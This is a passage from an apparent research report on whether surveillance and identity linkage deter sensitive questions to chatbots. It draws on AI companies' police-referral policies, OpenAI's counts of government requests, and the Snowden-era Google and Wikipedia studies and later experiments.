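EFF is especially worried about "keyword" warrants, in which police order a search engine to identify everyone who typed a certain phrase. Unlike ordinary warrants, which start with a suspect, these use a search phrase to find suspects. If police used such a warrant on a chatbot company, linking chats to identities would matter far more than it did for Heppner. Police could get the name of a woman who had asked about abortion pills through a verified account, but would have only an IP address to trace if she had asked without an account.

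Government agencies can already obtain users' names more easily than their conversations. In its reports on government requests, OpenAI distinguishes "content", meaning what users type and receive, from "non-content", such as names, email addresses and payment details. A subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval, can be enough to obtain non-content. For content, OpenAI gives a search warrant as an example of the legal process needed. Under its policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2026), the company discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

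Courts have not settled whether the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts when email and messaging providers may disclose what their users write, also protects chats with AI. In December 2026 a federal judge in California, deciding whether to publish the chats of a young woman who had killed eight people, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. Another company could still win with a better argument, but for now users cannot count on the act's protection.

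### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025, automated software flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not refer it to the police, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed a second account. The company discovered that account only after the killer's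 name became public, and then gave it to the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already begun changing its criteria, with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

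On one reading of the case, linking accounts to identities and reporting users to police could have saved lives. OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations and found them serious enough to close the account, so the company did not need to spy on more people. Police would have had eight months to act on a report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police. An identity check might also have stopped her from opening the second account.

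This reading has gaps. Nobody knows what police would have done with a report of conversations that contained no imminent plan. Requiring a verified name might have kept her off ChatGPT, but she could still have used another chatbot or planned alone. OpenAI seems to have had enough information to match her to an account once it knew her name. The failure in June 2025 was the decision not to refer her, and a passport scan would not have changed that decision.

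People in distress may stop confiding in chatbots if they think a company could send their words to the police. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She said she had been using Claude as a diary, according to a Cybernews report cited by Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*. They warn that companies may mistake fiction, jokes and venting for threats, and that people may hold back even when they need help. Someone who read about the arrest might hesitate to tell a chatbot about a violent thought that frightens her.

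Nobody has shown that either case had this effect. The evidence Cheon and colleagues cite comes from government surveillance of the internet, and they call it analogical. The same person can be dangerous and in need of help, which is a difficulty for both readings. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley described the chats as involving someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". If Van Rootselaar had expected a referral, she might not have typed anything, leaving OpenAI with no messages to detect.

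Survivors, witnesses and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI asked Judge Corley to keep all the chat logs sealed. On 3 December 2026 she ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She noted that no one in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the logs, and that the press had already reported much of their content.

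### When companies say they will go to the police

In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from six US companies, including privacy policies, safety notices and guides to government requests. They drew up eight criteria for a justified referral, based on the rules for when therapists, online platforms and email providers may pass on information. The criteria include serious harm, an imminent threat, an identifiable target, and a human decision based on facts in the conversation. Three of the researchers then independently rated the six companies on the eight criteria, making 48 judgments each. All three agreed on 41 in the final round and settled the other seven by majority.

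The table gives the grounds for disclosure that they found and what each company disclosed about how it decides.

| Company | Grounds for disclosure | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff review the conversation and its context |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Good-faith belief, at its sole discretion |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | The company's belief |
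| Meta | Emergencies such as a risk of death, but also fraud and threats to rights or property | Good-faith belief |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Good-faith belief |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property and personal safety | Not stated |

Google's and xAI's documents contain only general terms about sharing information outside the company and do not name the police as a recipient.

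The differences matter to people with lawful but sensitive questions. A threshold of serious harm to property could cover someone who rants about burning down an ex-husband's empty cabin, while a threshold of imminent harm to people probably would not. The differences matter more for self-harm. OpenAI stated in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, but the other five companies' documents do not rule out such referrals, so a suicidal person cannot tell from them whether police might come to the door. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending self-harm cases to crisis services instead of police, citing research in which people hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercive treatment.

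OpenAI's position is also less clear than the table suggests. Its safety notice describes a narrow threshold for referrals, threats to life or physical safety, but its privacy policy allows it to share information with governments to protect rights and property. Cheon and colleagues treated the notice as decisive. If the privacy policy takes precedence, none of the six companies has limited referrals to that threshold. Either way, none requires an identifiable target, lists the facts that lead to a referral, or promises to tell users afterwards. The study covers only what companies publish, so actual practice could be stricter or looser.

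On Schauer's account, such vagueness can itself deter people, even if companies rarely call the police.

### How often it happens

The Washington Post found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over the two years to August 2026, according to Slashdot's excerpt. The real number is surely higher, since police and civil litigants don't have to present in court everything they collect. OpenAI's half-yearly counts show the trend better.

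| Government requests to OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The first column comes from OpenAI's report for late 2024 and the last from its *Trust & transparency*. Requests for content rose about elevenfold in eighteen months. Requests for names, payment details and similar records rose just as fast, and in early 2026 they were four times as common as requests for the chats themselves. Anthropic, by contrast, reported no government requests for the first half of 2025.

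Disclosures are still very rare relative to the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts. Rakoff cites an estimate that one leading AI platform, presumably ChatGPT, has more than 800 million weekly users. That would put the rate at roughly one account in ten million over six months. The nurse in the earlier example put her chance of exposure at 1 in 1,000. At one in ten million, a $500,000 loss has an expected cost of about five cents.

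But she should not rely on that figure. It leaves out civil subpoenas, searches of homes and phones, and national security orders, which OpenAI may report only as a range from 0 to 249. It also leaves out cases where an employer or husband opens a laptop and reads the chats. And because it is an average that includes people whom nobody is investigating, the chance was far higher for someone like Heppner, who was already the target of a federal case.

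OpenAI also does not publish how many users it reports to the police, and a spokesperson declined to give the Washington Post that number. Without it, users and researchers cannot tell whether the Florida arrest was rare or routine. The company does publish a count of the reports that federal law requires it to make to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. It made 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026.

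Even complete counts would not show how many people had stayed silent, because court records contain only chats that someone chose to write. Heppner wrote out his defence strategy for Claude while he knew that federal prosecutors were investigating him. Someone in his position who decided not to would have left no such document for the FBI to find.

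## Web traffic: searches and encyclopedia reading after June 2013

Questions that people decide not to ask leave no record, so researchers check whether people look something up less often after learning that someone may be watching. The best-known studies of this kind centre on June 2013, when the public learned how much internet data the US government was collecting. They cover Google and Wikipedia because ChatGPT did not yet exist.

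### What Snowden disclosed

On 6 June 2013, The Guardian and The Washington Post published stories based on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from nine technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. The leak also showed that a secret court had ordered Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls. Stories about emails, online chats and browsing histories followed for months.

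Google had been part of PRISM since January 2009, according to the NSA's own slides, but the public learned of the surveillance in June 2013. The timing of the news had nothing to do with what people happened to be looking up that week, so researchers treat the disclosures as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that roughly mimics a deliberate experiment. In the decision rule from the theory section, the news raised p, the perceived chance of exposure, and left the true chance about the same. The news also spread widely. *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2018), a statement he wrote for a lawsuit against the NSA, cites a survey in which 87% of US adults had heard something about the government collecting data on calls and emails.

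That reach also makes the effect harder to measure, because it left no uninformed group to serve as a control. Researchers compare topics instead. If people fear a spy agency, they should read less about topics that might interest it and keep reading about everything else.

### Google searches in eleven countries

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the disclosures. Alex Marthews runs a campaign group called Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management. In a letter published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker admitted that she had expected to find no effect, while Marthews thought there might be one.

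Marthews and Tucker revised their paper more than once, and in the April 2015 version, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, they explain where the search terms came from. Roughly half came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, which includes "dirty bomb" but also "agriculture". Young professionals at a start-up centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, supplied 101 more that might embarrass someone without interesting the security services. For comparison, they added the top 50 searches of 2013 from a list that Google publishes, mostly celebrities, films and gadgets.

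Nearly 6,000 people on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site that pays for small online tasks, then rated one term each on a scale from 1 to 5. They estimated how likely they would be to get into trouble if the US government found out they had searched for it. They answered the same question about an employer, a relative and a close friend, along with separate questions about embarrassment. "Pipe bomb" scored 4 for trouble with the government, and "symptoms" scored 1. Most terms seemed fairly safe to the raters, and even those on the Homeland Security list averaged only 1.62.

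The search data came from Google Trends, which publishes an index from 0 to 100 of a term's popularity relative to all searches in the same place and period, but not the number of searches. Marthews and Tucker collected the index for every week of 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. They then estimated how much further the index fell after 6 June for terms with high ratings than for terms with low ones, allowing for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries, and weekly swings that affected all terms.

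The table shows their April 2015 estimates in index points, for terms that raters scored above average. The index averaged about 13 points.

| Terms with an above-average risk of | United States | Ten other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with the US government | −3.3 | −1.9 |
| Trouble with a close friend | +0.4 (not statistically significant) | −0.5 |

In that version they put the fall in government-sensitive searches at roughly 10%. Tucker's 2014 letter gave about 5% for the United States. By 2017 they had extended the comparison to 41 countries, and Penney reports that the version they published that year found a 4% fall. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, called headlines that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" and described the change as small but definite. That description seems fair for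 all three figures.

Marthews and Tucker checked the 2015 result in several ways. Government-sensitive searches in the United States still fell when they used only the five weeks on either side of 6 June. When they moved the date of the disclosures to June 2012, the effect disappeared, so it was not a seasonal pattern. The result did not change when they allowed for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA.

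The comparison terms have a problem that none of these checks fixes. They came from Google's list of searches that stood out in 2013, and many of those relate to events in the second half of the year. The "royal baby" was born in July, Apple released the iPhone 5s in September, and Nelson Mandela died in December. Searches for these terms would have jumped after June even without Snowden. Because raters considered the terms harmless, the jump exaggerates the fall in the more sensitive terms. The test with the 2012 date could not reveal this, since few people were searching for the iPhone 5s yet. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the estimates. It is unlikely to be zero, because a simple before-and-after chart in the 2015 version shows searches for the government-sensitive terms falling even without the comparison.

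### Did people stop searching for health terms?

The embarrassing search terms are the most relevant to sensitive help-seeking. They include "abortion", "depression", "suicide", "herpes", "bankruptcy", "bail bonds" and "divorce lawyer", which are close to what people now ask chatbots about. In the United States, Marthews and Tucker found no measurable fall in searches that might cause trouble with a friend, after controlling for the risk of trouble with the government. Americans as a group did not cut back on personal terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", according to Priceonomics. In the ten other countries, personal searches fell, and Tucker gave "eating disorder" as an example.

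*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* contains no separate estimate for health searches, so it cannot show that Americans kept asking about their health while foreigners stopped. The terms that raters thought riskiest with a friend included "white power", at 3.05, "suicide", at 2.68, and "abortion", at 2.30. "Herpes" scored 1.89, barely more than the rock band Nickelback at 1.85. "Therapist" scored 1.45, just under the average for all terms, so it probably counted as a low-risk search. "Flu", "tuberculosis" and "vaccine" were on the Homeland Security list. Medical searches were therefore on both sides of the comparison, and a fall in some of them could have gone unnoticed.

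The American result is also too imprecise to rule out a modest decline in personal searches. In the estimates that use the full rating scale, each extra point of risk with a friend was associated with a fall of 0.1 index points in the United States, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about three-quarters of a point.

One set of American figures is relevant to the nurse's problem. Searches for terms that raters thought could cause trouble with an employer fell by 1.2 index points for each extra point on the rating scale. But Marthews and Tucker tested that rating without holding the government rating constant, and the two were strongly correlated (0.72). Searching for pipe bombs at work, for example, could cause trouble with both an employer and the government. The decline may therefore just reflect the effect already found for the government rating.

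The evidence from abroad also has weaknesses. The paper lists its search terms in English, and it is unclear how well they match what a worried person in Brazil or Japan types. Google had a small share of the search market in South Korea and was not among the top two search engines in China, where people often reached it through connections that made them appear to be elsewhere.

Marthews and Tucker also divided the ten countries by whether they had national identity cards, which may affect how unusual an identity check feels. Personal searches fell about equally in both groups. Because each group had only five countries, Marthews and Tucker warn that such comparisons are only suggestive.

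They suggest that people who avoided terms that might interest the government may have been responding pragmatically to a specific danger, while people abroad who avoided personal terms may have been reacting more instinctively to the discovery that searches are not private. If so, the first reaction looks like deterrence and the second like discomfort at being watched, so both p and s in the decision rule would matter, but for different people.

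### How to separate a drop from a trend

Comparing averages before and after an event can mislead, because the numbers may have been rising or falling anyway. An interrupted time series is a study design that compares the level and trend of a measure before and after a dated event. Researchers usually analyse it with segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it:

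views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since + error

Here a is the starting level and b is the monthly growth before the event. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so c is the immediate jump or drop. "Months since" counts the months from the event, so d is the change in monthly growth. The error is the difference between the observed values and the fitted lines.

Suppose a group of web pages gets 100,000 views in January and gains 2,000 a month, reaching 106,000 in April. A scandal breaks at the start of May. Without it, we would expect the trend to continue, giving 108,000 views for May. The table shows three things that might happen instead, in thousands of views.

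| | Predicted by the old line | Drop that lasts | Drop that grows | Drop that fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 108 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| June | 110 | 92 | 89 | 95 |
| July | 112 | 94 | 88 | 100 |
| August | 114 | 96 | 87 | 105 |
| Immediate drop (c) | | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| Change in monthly growth (d) | | 0 | −3 | +3 |

The May figures alone don't distinguish these cases. By August, the shortfall in the last column has halved from 18,000 views to 9,000, while the shortfall in the column before it is still growing. For someone who needs medical information, this is the difference between putting off a question for a few months and giving it up. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, which is less reliable when the trend is based on fewer months.

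### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney used this method in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the study behind his claim that readers avoided articles on terrorism. Wikipedia publishes view counts for each article, so he used actual counts instead of Google's index. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched the terrorism section of the same Homeland Security list, such as those on dirty bombs, suicide attacks and eco-terrorism. Together they had over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

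To check that the topics were sensitive, he asked 415 people on Mechanical Turk how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring what people did online. The average rating was 2.62 out of 5. That was higher than their ratings on his other questions, such as whether reading about the topic could get them into trouble, but below the middle of the scale, so most of the topics made people only mildly nervous.

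Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. Penney then fitted the two lines, adjusting for total traffic to English Wikipedia. He repeated the analysis without the article on Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, and again with only the 31 articles his raters found most sensitive. For comparison, he used 25 articles about security agencies and related bodies, from another part of the same government list. He reasoned that these would attract similar readers but that hardly anyone would be afraid to look up the Department of Homeland Security.

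| Articles | Immediate drop in monthly views | As a share of views in May 2013 | Trend after June 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 853,586 | Almost 30% | Still rising slightly, no significant change |
| 47, without Hamas | 540,318 | Just under 20% | From a gain of 30,367 a month to a loss of 33,226 |
| 31 most sensitive | 262,075 | Over 25% | From rising to falling |
| 25 on security agencies | 1,099 (not statistically significant) | Close to zero | No significant change |

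People usually quote the figure of nearly 30%, but it depends on whether the article on Hamas is included. That article had about 72,000 views in an ordinary month. It had 928,533 in November 2012, when Israel and Hamas fought for eight days, and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when a longer war began. The first spike came before the disclosures and the second near the end of the data, so they tilt the trend lines both before and after the disclosures. Penney published the results with and without the article. Both versions show an immediate drop of between a fifth and a third of the traffic, but the long-term decline appears only when the article is left out.

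He had a good reason to leave it out, since a war explains those two months better than anything the NSA did. He also removed the article on the United Nations from the comparison group because it distorted the results. Both choices are defensible, but he made them after seeing which numbers stood out, so any finding that depends on them deserves less confidence.

The ratings offer some support for Penney's interpretation. The 31 articles rated most sensitive accounted for a third of all views in May 2013, and they immediately lost about 27% of their traffic. Subtracting them from the total suggests that the remaining articles, excluding the one on Hamas, lost roughly 15%. This figure is imprecise because Penney estimated each group separately. Still, if readers feared surveillance, they should have avoided the more worrying topics more, as they did here.

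### Objections to the Wikipedia study

Penney's numbers were examined unusually closely because they became evidence in court. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over its surveillance of internet traffic, and Penney gave an unpaid expert opinion for the foundation. The US Department of Justice asked a statistician, Salzberg, to examine Penney's data and method, and the *Salzberg Declaration* presents the findings.

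Salzberg plotted the 48 articles separately on a single chart. Penney (2019) objected in *Second Penney Declaration* that the chart's scale, which ran up to 600,000 views, flattened most of the lines until they were invisible. He added that studies with this design normally analyse totals. He was right about the chart, but a few popular articles can dominate a total, as the Hamas article did. Counting how many of the 48 articles fell relative to their own earlier traffic would show whether readers avoided the subject as a whole.

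The court papers also contain a dispute about the comparison articles. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Salzberg Declaration*, called them inappropriate as controls because people who read about a government department may be students or job applicants who have little in common with people who read about nerve agents. Penney defends the comparison on the grounds that both groups of articles come from the same official list and cover closely related subjects. In his 2018 declaration, he also analysed 34 articles about infrastructure and reported that none of his comparison groups showed a fall like the one in the terrorism articles. This makes a general fall in Wikipedia reading an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out an event that affected only interest in terrorism.

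One such event was the Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April 2013, seven weeks before the disclosures. If the attack sent people to Wikipedia to read about terrorism, views would have been unusually high in April and May and would have fallen in June even without Snowden. High views in the spring would also have steepened the trend line before June, making the gap between that trend and later views look larger. *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations*, a Reuters report reposted by AzVision, gives figures consistent with this explanation. Monthly views were as low as 2.2 million at one point in the earlier period, rose to 3 million just before the disclosures, and were back at 2.2 million two months later.

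Two facts count against Boston as the full explanation. Penney's outlier test flagged the two months of war in Gaza but not April or May 2013. Views also later fell below 2 million, lower than at any time before June, though the Reuters figures show them settling a little under 2.5 million by the end. His monthly totals can't resolve the question because June 2013 is a single data point that combines five days before the disclosures with twenty-five after. Daily counts, which the service he used also offered, could show whether readership fell in the week of 6 June or had been declining since early May.

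In 2017, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised the study's care but noted that it counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney allowed for Wikipedia's total traffic, but that total includes phones, so it would not reveal a shift between devices. The comparison articles are a better check. Their counts came from the same source and did not fall, so phones could explain the result only if people who read about terrorism had switched sooner than people who read about security agencies. A gradual move to phones also would not produce a sudden drop, although it might account for some of the later decline.

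The evidence is weakest on how long the effect lasted. Penney's data end in August 2014, and Salzberg pointed out that they cannot show what readers did in later years. Penney describes a study by Sören Preibusch, mainly of searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, software that hides a person's location online. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour right after the disclosures but that the change "faded quickly". His data end even earlier, in January 2014.

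Some of the missing readers and searchers may have used other sites instead. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew after the disclosures, but at the end of 2013 it had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google, according to Marthews and Tucker. That is too little to have accounted for a broad loss of Google searches, but government-sensitive searches are a tiny share of the total, and the people who make them might be especially likely to switch. Penney also could not tell whether people who avoided a Wikipedia article read the same information on another site.

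### From terrorism articles to medical questions

Together, the two studies indicate that fear of surveillance probably reduced lawful reading and searching in the summer of 2013. They are weaker evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot that asks for a passport.

Neither Google nor Wikipedia required a name, and usually the most anyone could see was a browser, an IP address or an account the user had chosen to sign in to. People still held back, so a chilling effect doesn't require identity linkage. But because nobody's anonymity changed in June 2013, the studies can't show how much a verified name would add. It might add little if the people most likely to hold back already assume that the authorities can find them, or a lot if most people had been relying on being hard to pick out among millions of users.

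An identity check also differs from a news story about mass surveillance because it is addressed to one person. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker accept that openly watching one person signals more interest in that person than collecting digital data from everyone does. Asking a user for a document in the middle of a conversation is closer to openly watching one person. Penney's conformity theory also predicts that a more personal threat would deter people more.

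A strong need for an answer, by contrast, makes people harder to deter. Somebody who reads about dirty bombs out of curiosity loses almost nothing by closing the page, so B in the decision rule is close to zero and a slight fear is enough to stop them. The woman who wants to know whether her bleeding is dangerous has far more to lose by not asking. The Hamas article had more readers during the war of July 2014, a year after the disclosures, than during the war of November 2012. Penney suggests that people wanted the information enough to set their worries aside, though he allows that the war may instead have attracted different readers who worried less about surveillance. If need overrides fear in the same way for urgent medical questions, percentages from the terrorism articles would overstate the effect on those questions. They might be a better guide to questions that people can put off,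 such as whether a painless lump is worth mentioning to a doctor.

The topics that seem dangerous have also changed. In 2013 women had a constitutional right to abortion throughout the United States, and Marthews and Tucker's helpers listed "abortion" as an embarrassing search, not a dangerous one. The Supreme Court removed that right in 2022, and some states have since banned the procedure. A woman in one of those states may now think that searching for "abortion" could get her into trouble with the government, and Americans did cut back on searches of that kind in 2013. The finding that their personal searches held steady that year is therefore weak evidence that she would still search for it.

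If the American pattern reflects deterrence, people avoid the topics that interest whoever they think is watching. In that case, the nurse would hold back only if she believed that her hospital could see her chats. Learning that her account was linked to her employer's might deter her, but news of NSA surveillance would not affect her much.

A provider could test some of this directly when New York's chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If it introduces age checks in the state that day, it could count the medical and legal questions it receives each day there and in neighbouring states, before and after. Unlike Penney's study, this comparison would include people who had not faced the change, and it could show whether any drop faded. It would measure the effect of age checks, which need not involve a name. The law's limits on chatbot memory start the same day, so the provider would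 have to separate people deterred by the check from people who left because of those limits.

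## Randomised experiments: what feeling watched did

Experimenters can randomly choose who gets a reminder of surveillance, which creates the comparison group that the Snowden studies lacked. If the people who got the reminder hold back more, the reminder is the likely cause, because an outside event such as a bombing or a war would have affected both groups. These experiments are less realistic, however, because participants know they are in a study and most only say what they would do.

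### Nineteen news stories in six weeks

The longest of these experiments took place in German-speaking Switzerland in September and October 2023. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, recruited internet users aged 16 and over and sent them 19 prompts, one every three days. Each prompt contained a notification about data use and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each came in two versions, one that mentioned dataveillance and one that covered the same topic without it. On abortion, for example, the control article reported a new ban in some US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they worried about how someone might use their data under the ban.

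Each participant was randomly assigned a version at every prompt, with a 70% chance of getting the surveillance version. Participants thought the study was about how people read news online. Of the 1,026 people who started, 827 completed at least 12 prompts, and the results cover only those 827.

After reading, participants answered questions about the article's topic. One asked whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it, and those who said yes had to paste in a result and a link. Another asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on it online. For some topics they were also asked a personal question, such as whether they had had a COVID vaccination, and could decline to answer because it made them uncomfortable.

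The table shows how responses changed when people read the surveillance version. An odds ratio below 1 means a comfortable response became less likely.

| Activity | Change after the surveillance version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | Odds ratio 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Sharing an opinion | −0.17 points on a scale of 1 to 5 | −0.21 to −0.13 |
| Disclosing personal information | Odds ratio 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.93 |

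These effects are small. Someone who would have felt comfortable searching 60% of the time would feel comfortable about 57% of the time after reading about surveillance. Someone who would normally answer 90% of the personal questions would answer about 87%. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, less than half the 0.36-point gap between women and men in the same study.

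The experiment mainly measured comfort. Its clearest result describes only how people thought they would feel about posting an opinion, because nobody actually posted one. The other two measures come closer to behaviour, since participants had to find a link or decide whether to reveal a fact about themselves. Some people may have said they were uncomfortable to avoid looking for a link, but they could do that after either version, so it would not explain the difference between them.

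It is less clear that the articles worked by making people feel watched. On a five-point scale, participants' sense of being watched averaged 3.77 after the surveillance version and 3.69 after the control, a difference of 0.08. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by about twice as much. If feeling watched were the only cause, a one-point increase in that feeling would lower comfort by about two points out of five, which is hard to believe. An article about women deleting period-tracking apps also describes what could happen to someone whose data gets out. It may have made readers think harder about C, the cost of exposure in the decision rule, as well as p, the chance of exposure.

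Festic and colleagues dropped two topics, household electricity use and the online grooming of children, because the surveillance versions had not made readers feel more watched. Dropping topics after seeing how people reacted can exaggerate an effect, but the result for opinions is so much larger than its margin of error that the dropped topics are unlikely to explain it.

The researchers estimated that the change in comfort with sharing opinions also varied between participants, from a fall of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. They suggest that the rises may reflect reactance. Women, older people and less educated people felt less comfortable sharing opinions and searching throughout, but there was no consistent evidence that the surveillance articles affected them more.

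In spring 2024 the team invited 33 of the participants to focus groups and showed them their own results. Most were not surprised. Some said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university that ran it. Festic and colleagues conclude that the experiment probably understates the effect. That is plausible, but people who have just learned that a study was about self-censorship may also find it easier to remember censoring themselves.

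### The same person on different days

The table shows within-person effects, which are changes in one person's behaviour or feeling between times of higher and lower exposure. Festic and colleagues compared each person's responses after surveillance articles with their responses after ordinary ones. A naturally guarded person is guarded in both conditions, so her temperament doesn't account for the difference.

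They also compared participants with one another to see whether those who had received more surveillance articles over the six weeks were less comfortable on average. The evidence for this was much weaker. Participants with more exposure tended to be less comfortable searching, but the researchers found no statistically significant link between exposure and comfort with sharing opinions or disclosing information.

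This is only weak evidence that the effect disappears within days, because the design could hardly have detected a difference between people. Everyone had the same 70% chance of receiving a surveillance article at each prompt, so most people received a similar number, typically around 13. Suppose one person got 11 and another got 15. If each article lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points on the day and had no later effect, their averages over 19 prompts would differ by less than 0.04 points. Participants' usual levels of comfort varied by more than 20 times that much.

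The estimates for differences between people are correspondingly imprecise. For opinions, the estimate is a fall of 0.42 points between seeing no surveillance articles and seeing only surveillance articles, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.9 to a rise of about 0.1. That range includes no effect, the fall of 0.17 found within people, and a fall several times larger. The study therefore shows that people reacted at the time but provides little evidence on whether the reaction lasted.

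In *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues (2024) tried to answer that question with a preliminary analysis of the same data. Participants' average sense of being watched rose from 3.53 at the first prompt to 3.80 at the last, yet their comfort with sharing opinions also rose, from 2.45 to 2.88, while their comfort with disclosing personal information fell slightly. Odermatt and colleagues suggest that chilling effects on disclosure accumulated because each new article arrived before people had recovered from the last one, while the effects on sharing opinions faded quickly.

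Both explanations are possible, but no group went six weeks without surveillance articles, so people may have become more comfortable giving opinions because they had got used to the study. Without that comparison group, we also can't tell from the experiment whether a chatbot user would get used to an identity check or resent it more each time.

### Reminders about governments and advertisers

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism scholar at Wayne State University, ran an earlier experiment in January 2015 with 255 American adults. She told about half of them, three times, that the NSA monitors the online activities of individual citizens. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes on Islamic State and rated how likely they were to like it, share it, comment on it or write their own post about the subject.

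The reminder made no difference on average, but its effect depended on what people thought about surveillance and about public opinion. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, the reminder made people who supported or tolerated surveillance more willing to speak when they held the majority view and less willing when they were in the minority. This looks more like the conformity Penney describes than fear of punishment. But Stoycheff did not assign people's attitudes at random, and a pattern that depends on three factors in a sample of 255 could easily be due to chance. The finding is also hard to apply to chatbots, because someone asking about a miscarriage in private has no audience to agree or disagree with her.

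In a later experiment with 540 Americans, published in 2023, Stoycheff changed a website's privacy policy to mention either cookies or content moderation. Both versions aroused negative feelings, but only the mention of cookies, which represented surveillance, had a chilling effect on political expression. Adding a national security justification reduced some of the fear but not the chilling effect. If people react to identity checks in the same way, a provider that explains them as a safety measure may ease users' fears without making them more willing to ask for sensitive help.

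How companies collect data may also matter. Joanna Strycharz and Claire Segijn tested several methods in an experiment with 536 people, reported in *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising* (2024). The chilling effects came mostly from watermarking, in which a phone's microphone picks up a signal hidden in the sound of a television programme so that advertisers can match the phone to the programme. Online profiling had less effect. The effects were also more common in the United States than in the Netherlands, where privacy law is stricter, but the countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that regulation prevents chilling effects. The watermarking result suggests that people react more to methods that seem intrusive, and a face scan may seem more intrusive than a password.

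The largest experiment took place in a much more repressive setting, Kazakhstan, where Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in November 2023. Some read that the government could access information about what they did online, others read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read only standard instructions. Everyone then answered four questions in random order. Three were politically sensitive: whether it was justified to join protests for political change, to help Russia avoid Western sanctions, and to invade Ukraine. The fourth, about working more than 50 hours a week, was included to check whether the message about government access made people refuse questions in general.

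In the control group, about 31% of responses to the sensitive questions were "prefer not to answer". The surveillance reminder raised this by 3.3 percentage points, so people withheld about one in 20 of the answers they would otherwise have given. It had no effect on answers to the question about working hours. Most of the effect came from the question about protests, which Karpa considers the most sensitive. Less than two years earlier, the Kazakh authorities had put down mass protests in which hundreds of people died.

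The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among those who didn't. Karpa argues that better-informed people have a clearer sense of which answers are dangerous. However, people who followed foreign media were still more willing to answer overall, and the others may already have been refusing so often that a reminder could add little. Even so, the result resembles Kappeler and colleagues' interviews, in which people who knew more about tracking were more likely to hold back.

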